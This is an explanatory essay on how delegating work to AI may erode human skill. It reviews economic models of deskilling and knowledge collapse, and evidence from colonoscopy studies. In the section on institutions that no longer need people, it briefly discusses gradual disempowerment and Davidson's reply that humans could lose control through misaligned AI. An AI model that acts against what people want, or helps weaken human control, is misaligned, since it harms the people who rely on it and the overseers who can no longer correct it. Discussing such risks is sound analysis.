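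These examples show what people did with their time, which is weaker evidence of skill than a test would be. Liu argues that judgement and critical thinking may become more valuable as AI takes over routine tasks, but gives no measurements and calls for researchers to make them. The large meta-analyses also cannot establish what happens to learning or skill over the longer term, as Vaccaro and colleagues say of the newer one.

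The new skill may also depend on the old one. Programmers who check code well have usually learned by writing it, and Appiah accepts that people need basic competence before they can work well with a machine. Workers also don't always get the freed time. A company can instead handle more cases with fewer staff, or hire less skilled people for less money. At a Boston bakery that the sociologist Richard Sennett studied, computerised ovens opened the work to a wider range of people and spared them burns and strained backs. The new staff also earned less and knew that they were not really bakers.

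## The view that employers delegate too much because others bear the cost

The head of a radiology department who expects to stay for three years can buy software that speeds up the work immediately. If the radiologists' unaided skill fades over the following ten years, most of the harm falls on the radiologists, the next head and the patients who arrive when the software is down. Economists who worry about this argue that delegating can make sense for a careful, well-informed manager and still leave other people, or the organisation's later output, worse off.

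Many employers seem to know about the problem. In a Boston Consulting Group survey cited in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. But the case that employers delegate too much because others bear the cost rests mostly on mathematical models. These can show that informed people could delegate too much, and under what conditions, but not how often they do.

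### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, consider one worker who can hand part of a job to an AI tool. Call the share handed over u, which runs from 0 to 1, and the worker's skill S, measured by what he or she produces alone. Output is then

y = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first term is the work the person still does unaided, and the second is the work done with the tool. In the second term, α is what the tool contributes whoever uses it, βS is an additional contribution that depends on the user's skill, and γu makes each further bit of delegation less useful than the last. Software for routine letters would have a high α and a low β. A system that gives a doctor several possible diagnoses with its reasoning would have a higher β, because an experienced doctor can spot flaws that a novice would miss.

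Skill changes according to a second equation:

dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

S̄ is the skill the worker would reach with constant practice, and κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. The worker's skill moves towards S̄ if they delegate nothing, and towards three-quarters of S̄ if they delegate a quarter of the work. The decision-maker knows all this and chooses u to maximise output over time, with later output discounted at rate δ.

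Caosun and Aral's basic illustration sets β = 1, κ = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and S̄ = 1, with time in years. Setting γ = 1 as well reduces the output equation to S + αu − u². An extra unit of skill is worth 1/(δ + κ), or 2.5, over the time it lasts. Delegation destroys skill at a rate of κ, so the marginal loss from delegating is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. The tool is therefore worth using only if α exceeds 0.75, in which case the best share to delegate is (α − 0.75)/2.

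If α = 1, the best share is 0.125. A fully skilled worker who used to produce 1 now produces about 1.11. Skill then falls slowly towards 0.875, and output falls with it. Output drops below 1 after about seven years and settles near 0.98.

The decision-maker foresaw all of this and adopted the tool anyway. Discounted output over the whole future adds up to 10.16 with the tool and 10 without it, because the good years come first. Caosun and Aral call this outcome a steady-state loss. It doesn't necessarily mean that anyone did something wrong, since a self-employed bookkeeper who made the same choice would just have preferred more output now to slightly more later.

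The augmentation trap is a worse outcome, in which the worker's discounted total is lower than it would have been without AI. Workers who choose their own usage can't fall into the trap in this model, since they could have chosen zero. The trap requires a decision-maker with different interests, such as a manager who will soon move on. In the paper's example, the manager has a three-year horizon (δ = 0.33), the worker plans for ten years (δ = 0.10), and the tool rewards skill a little more (α = 0.8, β = 1.3). The manager sets usage at 0.26, whereas the worker would have chosen 0.14, and skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86.

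Putting that manager in charge of the first example, with α = 1, is enough to cause the trap. Usage is again about 0.26. Output jumps to 1.19 and stays above its old level for roughly four and a half years, by which time the manager has left. The worker's discounted total is 9.97, just below 10, so the harm is small, but the same tool would have benefited the same worker under a more patient manager.

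Managers' short horizons are one cause of excessive delegation. Another is that employers have no reason to count what skill is worth to workers outside their current job, for example when they look for another one. Caosun and Aral contrast a software engineer in a city with many employers, who will resist losing the ability to code, with an engineer in a company town, who has much less reason to resist.

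The paper counts the worker's output as the worker's own gain, an assumption that fits the bookkeeper better than it fits an employee. If a lender's loan officers are on fixed salaries, the lender gains from the early rise in output, while the officers only lose skill. But if their pay never depended on what they could do unaided, they may lose very little.

### What a better tool changes

The table applies the same equations to two tools, keeping β and γ at 1. The last column uses the worker's discount rate in every row.

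| Tool and decision-maker's horizon | Share delegated | Output at the start | Long-run skill | Long-run output | Worker's discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| α = 1, ten years | 0.125 | 1.11 | 0.875 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| α = 1, three years | 0.26 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9.97 |
| α = 1.5, ten years | 0.375 | 1.42 | 0.625 | 1.05 | 11.41 |
| α = 1.5, three years | 0.51 | 1.51 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 11.22 |

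With a ten-year horizon, the worker loses three times as much skill with the better tool, yet output settles above its old level. A tool makes up for the skill it displaces in the long run only if α is above 1.25. Tools with α between 0.75 and 1.25 are good enough to adopt but fall short of this. A loss of skill among staff therefore doesn't by itself show that delegation was a mistake, because an employer would also have to know how good the tool is.

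This matters a great deal when AI improves quickly. The loss with the weaker tool takes seven years to appear, and few employers will still be using the same AI by then. Suppose α rises from 1 to 1.5 after three years. Output would be about 1.04 just before the upgrade, jump to about 1.35 and then slide towards 1.05, without ever falling below 1. Repeated upgrades could keep preventing the loss of output. That weakens the prediction that later output will suffer, but the predicted loss of skill grows, because each upgrade makes it worthwhile to delegate more.

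Impatience also moves the dividing line, to about 1.52 for a manager with a three-year horizon. This is why output in the last row ends slightly below 1 even with the better tool. The worker is still much better off over a career because the early gains are so large.

These calculations leave out breakdowns. A worker whose skill has settled at 0.625 would produce 0.625 on a day without the tool, nearly 40% less than before it was introduced. Ignoring any practice the worker got during outages, the long-run gain would disappear if the better tool were unavailable more than about one-ninth of the time. Few ordinary office systems are that unreliable. But if a hospital can't read its scans for a day, the harm may far exceed the value of a day's normal output, and much rarer failures would then erase the gain.

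### Who gets to stay in practice

The model in *Managing the Human Fallback* centres on AI breakdowns. Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI's capability from its reliability, meaning how often it works. A firm decides how much to keep each worker engaged, for instance by having them review the AI's output or do some of the work themselves. The workers are worse at the task than the AI, so engaging them lowers current output. The firm may do it anyway so that someone competent is available when the AI fails.

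Workers in this model forget when the AI works and they aren't involved. They learn by being involved, but how much they learn depends on how reliable the AI is. They have nothing useful to learn from an AI that never works, and they get no practice at taking over if it never fails. Singh and colleagues represent this by multiplying the chance that the AI works by the chance that it fails, which gives the largest product when both are one-half.

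In line with Bainbridge's irony, the share of work that must go through a worker just to keep their skill steady rises with the AI's reliability. With the learning and forgetting rates in the paper's illustrations (0.5 and 0.3), that share is about 55% if the AI fails half the time, 86% if it fails one time in ten and 98% if it fails one time in a hundred.

If workers can't move to another employer, the firm engages its least-skilled people most. They have the most to learn, and raising their skill adds less to the wage bill than raising the skill of someone already well paid. The firm wants them to be only good enough to take over when the AI fails. It engages them less as the AI becomes more reliable, because it expects to need them less. The AI's future capability doesn't affect how much the firm engages them, because their skill matters only when the AI is off.

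The pattern can reverse when workers are free to leave. Singh and colleagues imagine two identical firms that must pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete by offering jobs that teach more. The workers most worth attracting this way are usually those just below the AI's level, because involving them reduces output the least and extra skill raises their future pay the most. On this reasoning, a hospital would give most of the practice to its weakest radiologists if its staff had nowhere else to work, but to stronger ones if it had to compete for staff.

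Competition for staff is a partial answer to the complaint that employers ignore the value of skill, because a firm may pay for practice to keep good workers who would otherwise leave. But this works only if workers can tell which jobs keep them skilled, and it may leave the weakest workers with less practice than before.

Under competition, engagement in the paper's numerical example is highest when the AI fails about half the time. When failures are rarer than that, workers learn less from each hour of engagement, so firms cut back on it. When failures are more common, firms cut back because lost output reduces the profit on each worker. An ordering or credit-scoring system that failed half the time would not stay in use for long, so the model implies that greater reliability means less practice for the systems companies rely on. The peak weakens or disappears if workers learn only from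 failures, or only from working alongside a functioning AI.

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a competitive firm won't pay for general training, because a trained worker can earn the full value of that training at any firm. Singh and colleagues get the same result when workers give little thought to what a job teaches: each firm engages its workers no more, and usually less, than it would if they couldn't leave. In another example, one of two identical firms keeps its workers fully engaged, while the other engages nobody and later draws on the skill its rival has built. The second firm earns 7.732 per worker and the first 7.465, a difference of almost 4%. If every firm tried this, there would be no skilled people left to hire, hence the worry about skills across society.

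This is the clearest illustration of the view, since the firm that keeps people in practice helps pay for its competitor's fallback. However, the example uses an AI that fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so it shows that free-riding can benefit a firm, but not that it does with today's systems. Singh and colleagues also assume that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill without practice. In this model, a radiologist who reads scans better than the software could never get worse, so it leaves out skill loss among many of the people hospitals would most want to protect.

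### When delegation feeds on itself

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) propose a model in which nobody plans ahead. People compare the AI's recent results with their own and delegate more if the AI did better, or less if it did worse. Their skill grows with practice and decays with delegation. Changes in skill then affect the next comparison, and therefore how much they delegate.

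If people delegated a fixed share of their work, the damage would be limited. In the paper's default settings, someone who always delegates a third of their work ends up with half of the maximum skill, whatever level they started from. But if people adjust how much they delegate based on results, that middle level becomes unstable. Someone slightly above it gets better results alone, so they delegate less and improve until they do everything themselves, while someone slightly below it gets better results from the AI, so they delegate more and get worse until they hand over everything and have no skill left.

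Caosun and Aral find a similar split when a tool helps unskilled workers much more than skilled ones. In their example, workers who start below about a third of their potential lose all their skill, and those who start above it reach their full potential. For a worker near that boundary, a small change in the manager's planning horizon can determine which of these happens.

Better AI puts more people on a path to low skill. A person exactly as good as the AI, with both at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, starts to decline after delegating more than a third of the work. If both are at 0.8, the threshold falls to 11%. Huang and Vishnoi prove that better AI never raises, and usually lowers, the share of work that a person of any given skill can safely delegate. A better AI outperforms more people, and for longer, so people who compare its results with their own keep seeing reason to delegate more.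 Beginners are the most exposed because almost any system outperforms them.

These results only indirectly support the idea that employers offload costs onto others, because nobody in Huang and Vishnoi's model has conflicting interests and the person who delegates is also the one who loses the skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which workers choose how much effort to make. With more help from AI, they try less hard, learn less and can end up less productive. Even with skill held constant, making an unreliable tool better when it works can lower average productivity, because workers make less effort and then have little to fall back on when it fails.

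So making employers bear the full cost might not be enough. A manager who has a ten-year contract and wants a skilled team could still move more work to the AI after each monthly comparison if the comparison covers only results. In other models, the employer has to pay people to stay alert. Singh and colleagues describe one by Bastani and Cachon in which motivating vigilance becomes so expensive as the AI improves that a firm may prefer a less reliable system.

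Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts out worse than the AI can gain from delegating for a while and later perform worse than if they had never used it. This result depends on the generous assumption that anyone can approach a perfect score with enough practice, while the AI always falls short of one, so delegation eventually gives worse results. But where a system outperforms fully practised experts, as o1 did with the Boston emergency patients, people who delegate everything may lose their skill and still get better results than they would have alone.

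### How much depends on the assumptions

Caosun and Aral assume that using AI always reduces skill on balance, which they acknowledge excludes tools that teach. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. It leaves open whether generative AI will follow that pattern.

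The model also includes only one skill, so it leaves out any new skills that workers gain while an old one fades. Caosun and Aral accept that such workers could end up better off even where the model gives a long-run loss. Huang and Vishnoi tried versions with several skills, and versions in which people learn something by studying the AI's answers. There were still two stable outcomes, although the lower one was no longer a complete loss of skill when people learned from the AI. Some of these results come from simulation rather than proof. The assumption of a single skill therefore seems to matter more for whether the worker is worse off overall than for whether a neglected skill fades.

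The faster workers forget, the narrower the range of tools that are worth adopting but cause a long-run loss. Caosun and Aral use a forgetting rate of κ = 0.3 as an illustration. At that rate, a worker who stops using AI takes about 2.3 years to recover half of the lost skill, and the range is 0.75–1.25. *Procedural skill retention and decay* estimates that accuracy gains in movement skills halve in about six and a half months, which corresponds to a κ of roughly 1.3 and a range of about 0.93–1.07. For expertise that takes around a decade to build, Caosun and Aral use κ = 0.1, which widens the range to 0.5–1.5.

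Slow forgetting is more dangerous in this model because the loss arrives so late that the decision-maker hardly counts it, and undoing it takes just as long. This would make experienced credit analysts and diagnosticians more vulnerable than people whose skills fade within months. But the model uses one number for the speed of both forgetting and relearning, while old typewriting experiments suggest that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. If that is also true of professional judgement, slow forgetting is less dangerous than the model implies. Huang and Vishnoi say that their own model describes general patterns and is not calibrated to real behaviour.

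Another assumption is that the AI stays the same. In *The Capability Transfer*, a working paper revised in October, Catrinescu (2026) reproduces Caosun and Aral's thresholds of 0.75 and 1.25, then lets the AI take on a growing share of a firm's tasks. In the model, junior staff do the work the AI covers and senior staff do the rest. Juniors become senior by practising without AI on work it doesn't cover, so they have fewer chances to learn when they delegate more or when the AI covers more.

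Catrinescu simulates such a firm from 2022 to 2050. In the main scenario, its wage bill is 21% lower by 2035, but it produces new senior staff at only 36% of the original rate. Output doesn't suffer until 2032, when the firm no longer has enough senior staff. It leaves 1.5% of its work undone by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Better AI postpones the loss but doesn't prevent it, because the people who could have done the remaining work never acquired the skill.

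The size of the loss depends heavily on how the AI improves. If the AI supplier takes on new types of task twice as fast, the loss in 2050 falls from 9.1% to 7.1%. If the AI instead becomes more productive on the tasks it is given, with α at 2.0 rather than 1.6, the loss rises to 19.9%, because juniors delegate more of their work and practise less. Pointing out that AI is improving fast is therefore not a sufficient reply to this view, though it was a fairly good reply to the single-worker model.

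A manager with a three-year horizon would barely notice any of this. At that manager's discount rate, Catrinescu values the savings in the main scenario at €14,000 per unit of work and the lost output at less than €1,000. Taking a longer view doesn't by itself make the losses exceed the savings. For a team that had ten senior and about fourteen junior members in 2022, Catrinescu estimates that even in the most severe case, in 2050, the employer saves about €1.15 million a year in wages and loses output worth €454,000. Catrinescu calls the output figure a lower bound, because the undone work is the more valuable kind, and doesn't estimate the cost of the firm's reduced ability to handle new problems. Whether the firm ends up worse off depends on those omitted costs.

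Many of the inputs are assumptions too, including how skilled a senior has to be, how quickly the AI takes on new tasks and what share of a firm's work no outside supplier could learn. Catrinescu found no published measurement of the last two. In the main scenario, the AI's coverage rises only from 50% of tasks in 2022 to 57% in the mid-2030s, and it can never exceed 77% of the work that firms have in common. That is a cautious forecast given how much AI changed between 2022 and 2026. If AI covered nearly everything, the firm would need few senior people and would lose much less when they disappeared. If the firm's work changed twice as fast as Catrinescu assumes, so that the AI kept falling behind, the loss in 2050 would be 16.3%.

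Caosun and Aral suggest an experiment that would test this view more directly than further modelling. A company would randomly assign managers to bonuses based on either short-term results or several years' performance. If short horizons lead to too much delegation, managers with short-term bonuses should use AI more heavily, and their staff should lose more skill. They expect this only where the tool's quality is close to the range that causes a long-run loss. Where the tool is clearly good enough to leave everyone better off, the length of the bonus period should make no difference.

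## The view that a whole society can lose the ability to take work back

A hospital whose radiologists can no longer read scans unaided can hire replacements from another hospital or send its staff there to retrain. Neither option works once every hospital has delegated the same task. In the model by Singh and colleagues, the firm that kept nobody in practice did well only because its rival kept people in practice. People who hold this view therefore think a society can lose more than the sum of what its employers lose, and that it might be unable to take work back even after deciding that it should.

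Once a skill has died out, nobody is left to teach it. The Naval Academy could bring back navigation by the stars because some people still knew how to do it. People would also be unable to check the machines' work. If no doctor could diagnose unaided, a health service would have to check its diagnostic system with other AI systems or trust the supplier's claims.

Shared systems also fail together. Suppose each of 100 hospitals loses its scan-reading software on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, about one hospital is without the software on an average day, and its neighbours can take the urgent scans. If all 100 depend on one supplier, they all lose the software on the same day. The average number of failures is the same, but the harm is much greater unless enough people can still read scans without the software.

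### How shared knowledge could run down

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this worry mathematically. One of its examples is a person deciding how to invest. She needs general knowledge, such as what bonds, shares and options are and how markets have been doing. She also needs to know her own situation: how much risk she can bear, when she will need the money, and whether her other income would fall along with share prices. The two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that each is worth more when she has more of the other.

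She often acquires both at once, since reading about finance also makes her think about what she wants. Some of what she learns also reaches other people, but she gets almost nothing for that, so it doesn't affect how hard she studies. Similarly, a programmer who fixes a rare bug benefits from the fix, while a clear public explanation mostly helps strangers.

An AI agent can now recommend a portfolio that suits an investor. She studies less, and her decision today is at least as good as before. But she also contributes less to society's general knowledge, which needs constant renewal because new financial products and diseases keep appearing. As a result, the next group of investors inherits less of it.

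In the simplest version of the model, a person's payoff is

G(X) × G(Y) − cost of effort

X is the precision of society's general knowledge, and Y is the precision of what the person knows about her own situation. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the error.) G converts each into the probability of getting that part of the decision right. Effort and AI advice both raise Y, so better advice makes effort less worthwhile. General knowledge then changes from one period to the next:

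next X = 1 / (1/(X + C) + d)

C is the amount everyone's effort adds to X, and d measures how fast the world changes. If d is 0.1 and X is 5, a C of 5 keeps X at 5. If AI advice halves C, X falls to about 4.3 in the next period and eventually to 3.9, even if people cut their effort no further. In the model they do cut it further, because understanding your own situation is less useful when you know less about investing in general.

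### The tipping point

Whether this decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people change their effort when its reward changes by 1%. The critical value is 4. When little general knowledge is left, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 4, the effort people make also falls to about a quarter. With a higher elasticity, their effort falls faster than the effort needed, and the remaining knowledge is lost.

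Above an elasticity of 4, a society's knowledge settles at either a high level or zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a threshold. More accurate AI raises that threshold. Past a certain accuracy, the high level is no longer possible and knowledge falls to zero wherever it started, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. Below 4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, but that knowledge would recover if people stopped using the advice.

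An elasticity of 4 is a very strong reaction, since someone whose reward for studying halved would cut their studying by about 94%. However, the critical value is lower if people's public contributions fall faster than their effort. If contributions vary with the square of effort, the critical value is 2, and someone whose reward halved would cut their studying by 75%.

The model also implies that better advice can leave people worse off in the long run, even though each person is right to take it. Suppose investors get the general part of a decision right 90% of the time and the personal part right 60% of the time, and so get both right 54% of the time. AI advice raises their accuracy on the personal part to 95% and their overall success to about 86%. If their general knowledge then erodes until they get that part right only half the time, their overall success falls below 48%. These figures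 are invented and ignore the effort people save. In the model, welfare rises with the accuracy of the advice up to a point and then falls. This is because improving advice that is already good adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm as less of it remains.

### Making the advice worse on purpose

Acemoglu and colleagues analyse one remedy in which a regulator adds random error to the AI's recommendations. The regulator would first suppress the advice completely so that people study again and rebuild general knowledge. It would then let the advice return, but permanently cap its accuracy at the level that is best for long-run welfare. If the AI were less accurate than that, no cap would be necessary.

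The moratorium works only if general knowledge is still above the threshold that would apply without AI. A society that waited too long could switch off all its AI and still not recover.

The cap would also be hard to set. In the case with a trap, and in a society that pools its knowledge very well, the best cap is more than 80% of the precision at which knowledge collapses. A regulator that set the cap slightly too high could therefore cause the collapse it was trying to prevent. Capping a diagnostic system would also mean knowingly giving today's patients worse advice for the sake of later ones.

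Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the cap politically infeasible in most settings, because no developer wants to degrade its own product and a country that imposed the cap alone would fall behind. They allow that a single profession might manage it, since several already restrict how people give advice. They prefer the model's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better through professional bodies, universities and open repositories. This always raises welfare in the model, and a country can do it alone, but it helps slowly. Once the pool is large, it must grow to roughly the square of its original size to double the accuracy a society can withstand.

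*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a companion model of how a society pools its knowledge. In it, replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

### Objections to the model

Kallel and El Louadi mainly argue against the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They point to AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures any biologist can use. There is now a more striking example. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

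Acemoglu and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In an extension of the model, AI adds general knowledge at a fixed rate, however accurate its advice becomes. General knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, but it can still settle at a low level, and more accurate advice still reduces it. Kallel and El Louadi instead let the rate increase as AI improves, and general knowledge can then rise overall. The progress in mathematics supports Kallel and El Louadi's version, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer. A bank has to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so AI may add to general knowledge about lending more slowly.

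People may also be unable to use what AI discovers. Computers have checked the Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines of code. But *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it unreadable. Mathematicians can build on the result without understanding why it is true, but someone who had to take over from a failed diagnostic system would need that kind of understanding.

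Another gap is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the tipping point depends. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary a lot, because licensing rules, legal liability and professional pride keep doctors learning even when a machine answers well. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the centre that published the model, likewise says that in professions with mandatory training, AI would erode knowledge but not eliminate it. A complete collapse of medical knowledge is therefore unlikely, but ordinary investors don't have to keep learning.

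The best evidence that people do contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The programmers may have stopped working problems out, or they may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company websites. They may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems. Kallel and El Louadi suggest testing these explanations by following teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting what they contribute across many public places.

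In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that everyone in the model belongs to a single generation that studies only for its own benefit. Robbins argues that real societies also contain older experts whose main work is passing on what they know, and that because AI advice gives them little reason to stop teaching, general knowledge would never reach zero. This is a good objection to total collapse, but those experts learned by doing the work. If newcomers don't do it, the next generation will have fewer such experts. Catrinescu's simulated firm runs short of senior staff for much the same reason.

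In the investment example, customers don't need to know what a bond is to use a service that chooses the portfolio and places the trades. This is a further difficulty for the model, which assumes that advice about your own situation is worthless without general knowledge. The assumption is more convincing for the people who have to judge whether the service is any good. There are far fewer of them, so a society might keep enough general knowledge to judge such services even if most investors had none.

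### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with power more than knowledge. It argues that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's work. Companies need employees, who can strike, and governments need officials and soldiers, who could refuse an order. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes also has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, many more governments could end up in that position.

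A society can lose the ability to take work back without anyone planning it. Firms that insist on close human oversight of investment or supply chains would lose business to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues add that expecting automation is enough to reduce training, because neither employers nor workers want to invest in a skill that a machine may soon replace. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

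Skill loss plays a limited part in this argument. A company can stop needing its loan officers while they are still excellent at their jobs, because the AI is cheaper. Keeping them in practice would therefore not restore their bargaining power in normal times. Practice would make it easier to return the work to people, and a threat to do so is credible only if somebody could do the work.

Tom Davidson gives the main reply in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He accepts that people could lose control without any AI deliberately seeking power, but he thinks the most convincing versions of this scenario depend either on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what people want, or on a few people gaining most of the power. If AI systems faithfully served their owners, people could live on investments or on taxes from AI companies, and could ask the systems to warn them when they were losing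 influence.

This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. It is less reassuring for someone who owns no AI or shares, because they would be just as dependent if a few people were in charge. Income from investments or benefits is also a poor substitute for a skill that others will pay for. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on a state payment has little to fall back on if the state cuts it.

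In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection, that the story includes feedback that speeds up the decline but no resistance to slow it. Jedlička expects people to organise and fight over AI, perhaps long before it can do everything they fear. That seems likely, and early resistance would have the best chance because employers would still need the people resisting. Later resistance could lead to a law requiring human decisions when too few people are still able to make them.

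### Would the loss be permanent?

Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of influence they fear as "effectively irreversible". A loss of skill would not be effectively irreversible just because retraining is expensive. A country that had lost its credit analysts could train new ones from books and old case files, but if the expertise took a decade to build, the country would have to manage without them until then. A firm that started retraining alone would also have to pay for it while its competitors kept using AI.

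AI could help teach the skill, which makes permanent loss less likely. A country unhappy with one supplier could have another company's system train its staff. This would not help if people needed the skill because the systems had stopped working or they no longer trusted any of them.

Irreversibility matters because keeping a skill unnecessarily is easier to correct than losing one that is needed. A health service that pays some radiologists to keep practising without automated help can stop at any time, but if it lets the skill go, it can't get it back quickly. Suppose this reserve costs £1 million a year and would prevent £200 million of harm if the automated systems failed for a long period. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a failure is above 0.5%, so it can be worth having even if it will probably never be used.

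Nobody knows the real figures, and the same reasoning could justify preserving almost any old skill, such as Morse code. The argument is most persuasive for work that would still have to be done after a failure and could not wait for people to retrain. Reading emergency scans clearly qualifies, and portfolio rebalancing probably doesn't. Even for such work, the argument supports keeping a reserve of practised people, which is compatible with delegating most of the work.

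## Do experienced clinicians get worse without the machine?

Proponents of all four views accept that people get worse at work they stop doing. But experienced doctors who use AI rarely stop doing the work, so it is less obvious how much skill they lose. Almost all the direct measurements come from colonoscopy, where three research groups have tracked doctors' unaided performance after detection software was introduced and reached conflicting results.

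### A fall at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured the six-point fall that Appiah mentions. They studied four Polish centres that installed detection software for a trial between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. They compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the installation with those from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

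The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before they had the software, they found an adenoma or a cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it.

Chance could produce some of that difference. If every examination is independent of the others, the standard error of the difference is

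√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed fall, so it runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points and excludes zero.

The examinations were not fully independent, because only 19 doctors did all of them. If one busy doctor did worse over the winter, dozens of results would get worse together. Suppose the true change varied from doctor to doctor with a standard deviation of 8 points. Averaging over 19 doctors would then add an uncertainty of 8/√19, or 1.8 points. Combined with the 2.3 points above, this gives a standard error of 2.9 points and widens the range to roughly zero to 12 points. Reducing this extra uncertainty would require more doctors rather than more patients per doctor. Budzyń and colleagues' statistical model allows for some doctors finding more adenomas than others throughout,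 but not for differences in how much each doctor's detection rate changed.

The results suggest that some doctors' detection rates changed much more than others'. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for about two-thirds of that shortfall. There is no obvious reason why the software would affect women more, so the difference may be due to a few individuals or the places they worked.

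Nobody can say which individual doctors got worse, because they averaged only 42 unaided examinations each before the software was introduced and 34 after. The gastroenterologist Rajiv Bhuta told The Hospitalist that his own detection rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in a dataset that small. That is plausible, since the standard error on 42 examinations is about seven percentage points.

The size of the drop also varied by centre. Detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest starting rate, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the one with the lowest. Shazia Siddique, in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, takes this as a sign that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues mention another possible explanation, regression to the mean. A centre with the highest rate over three months has probably had some luck,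 so its rate is likely to fall afterwards. This could explain why the top centre's rate fell furthest, but not why the combined rate of all four centres fell.

Any growths the doctors missed were mostly not the most dangerous ones. The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and cancers in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they fit Siddique's comment that cancers and large polyps are easier to see.

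### What else changed that winter

The doctors also did worse than expected with the software on. They found an adenoma or a cancer in 186 of 734 aided examinations (25.3%), below their earlier unaided rate of 28.4%. That gap could be due to chance, but Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same and the software had worked as well as in those trials, the aided rate would have been about 36%.

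Skill atrophy alone doesn't explain this well. The software should catch some of what less careful doctors overlook, so atrophy should lower the aided rate less than the unaided one. But the aided rate was about 11 points below what would be expected from the trials, while the unaided rate fell by six. Either adenomas were harder to find or less common that winter for some other reason, or the software helped little in these clinics.

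In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical summary of the Polish study, Margaret Zhou (2025) reports that doctors at the Stanford clinic where she works found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with AI software and 41.8% without it. An Israeli study of 30 gastroenterologists also found lower detection in the six months after AI was introduced than in the six months before, according to *Artificial intelligence-aided colonoscopy does not increase cancer detection* (Gotkine, 2022).

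The mix of patients changed. In the later period their median age was 59 rather than 62, which would lower the detection rate, but 45% of them were men rather than 38%, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. They couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients. Zhou adds that it is unclear from the paper whether the later patients who had unaided examinations were chosen at random.

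Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The four centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. The increase makes this explanation look stronger than it is, because the doctors had stopped doing screening examinations, which the study didn't count. The waiting list seems a likelier problem, since patients who could wait may have had fewer adenomas. The study didn't record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths, so it can't show whether they were rushing.

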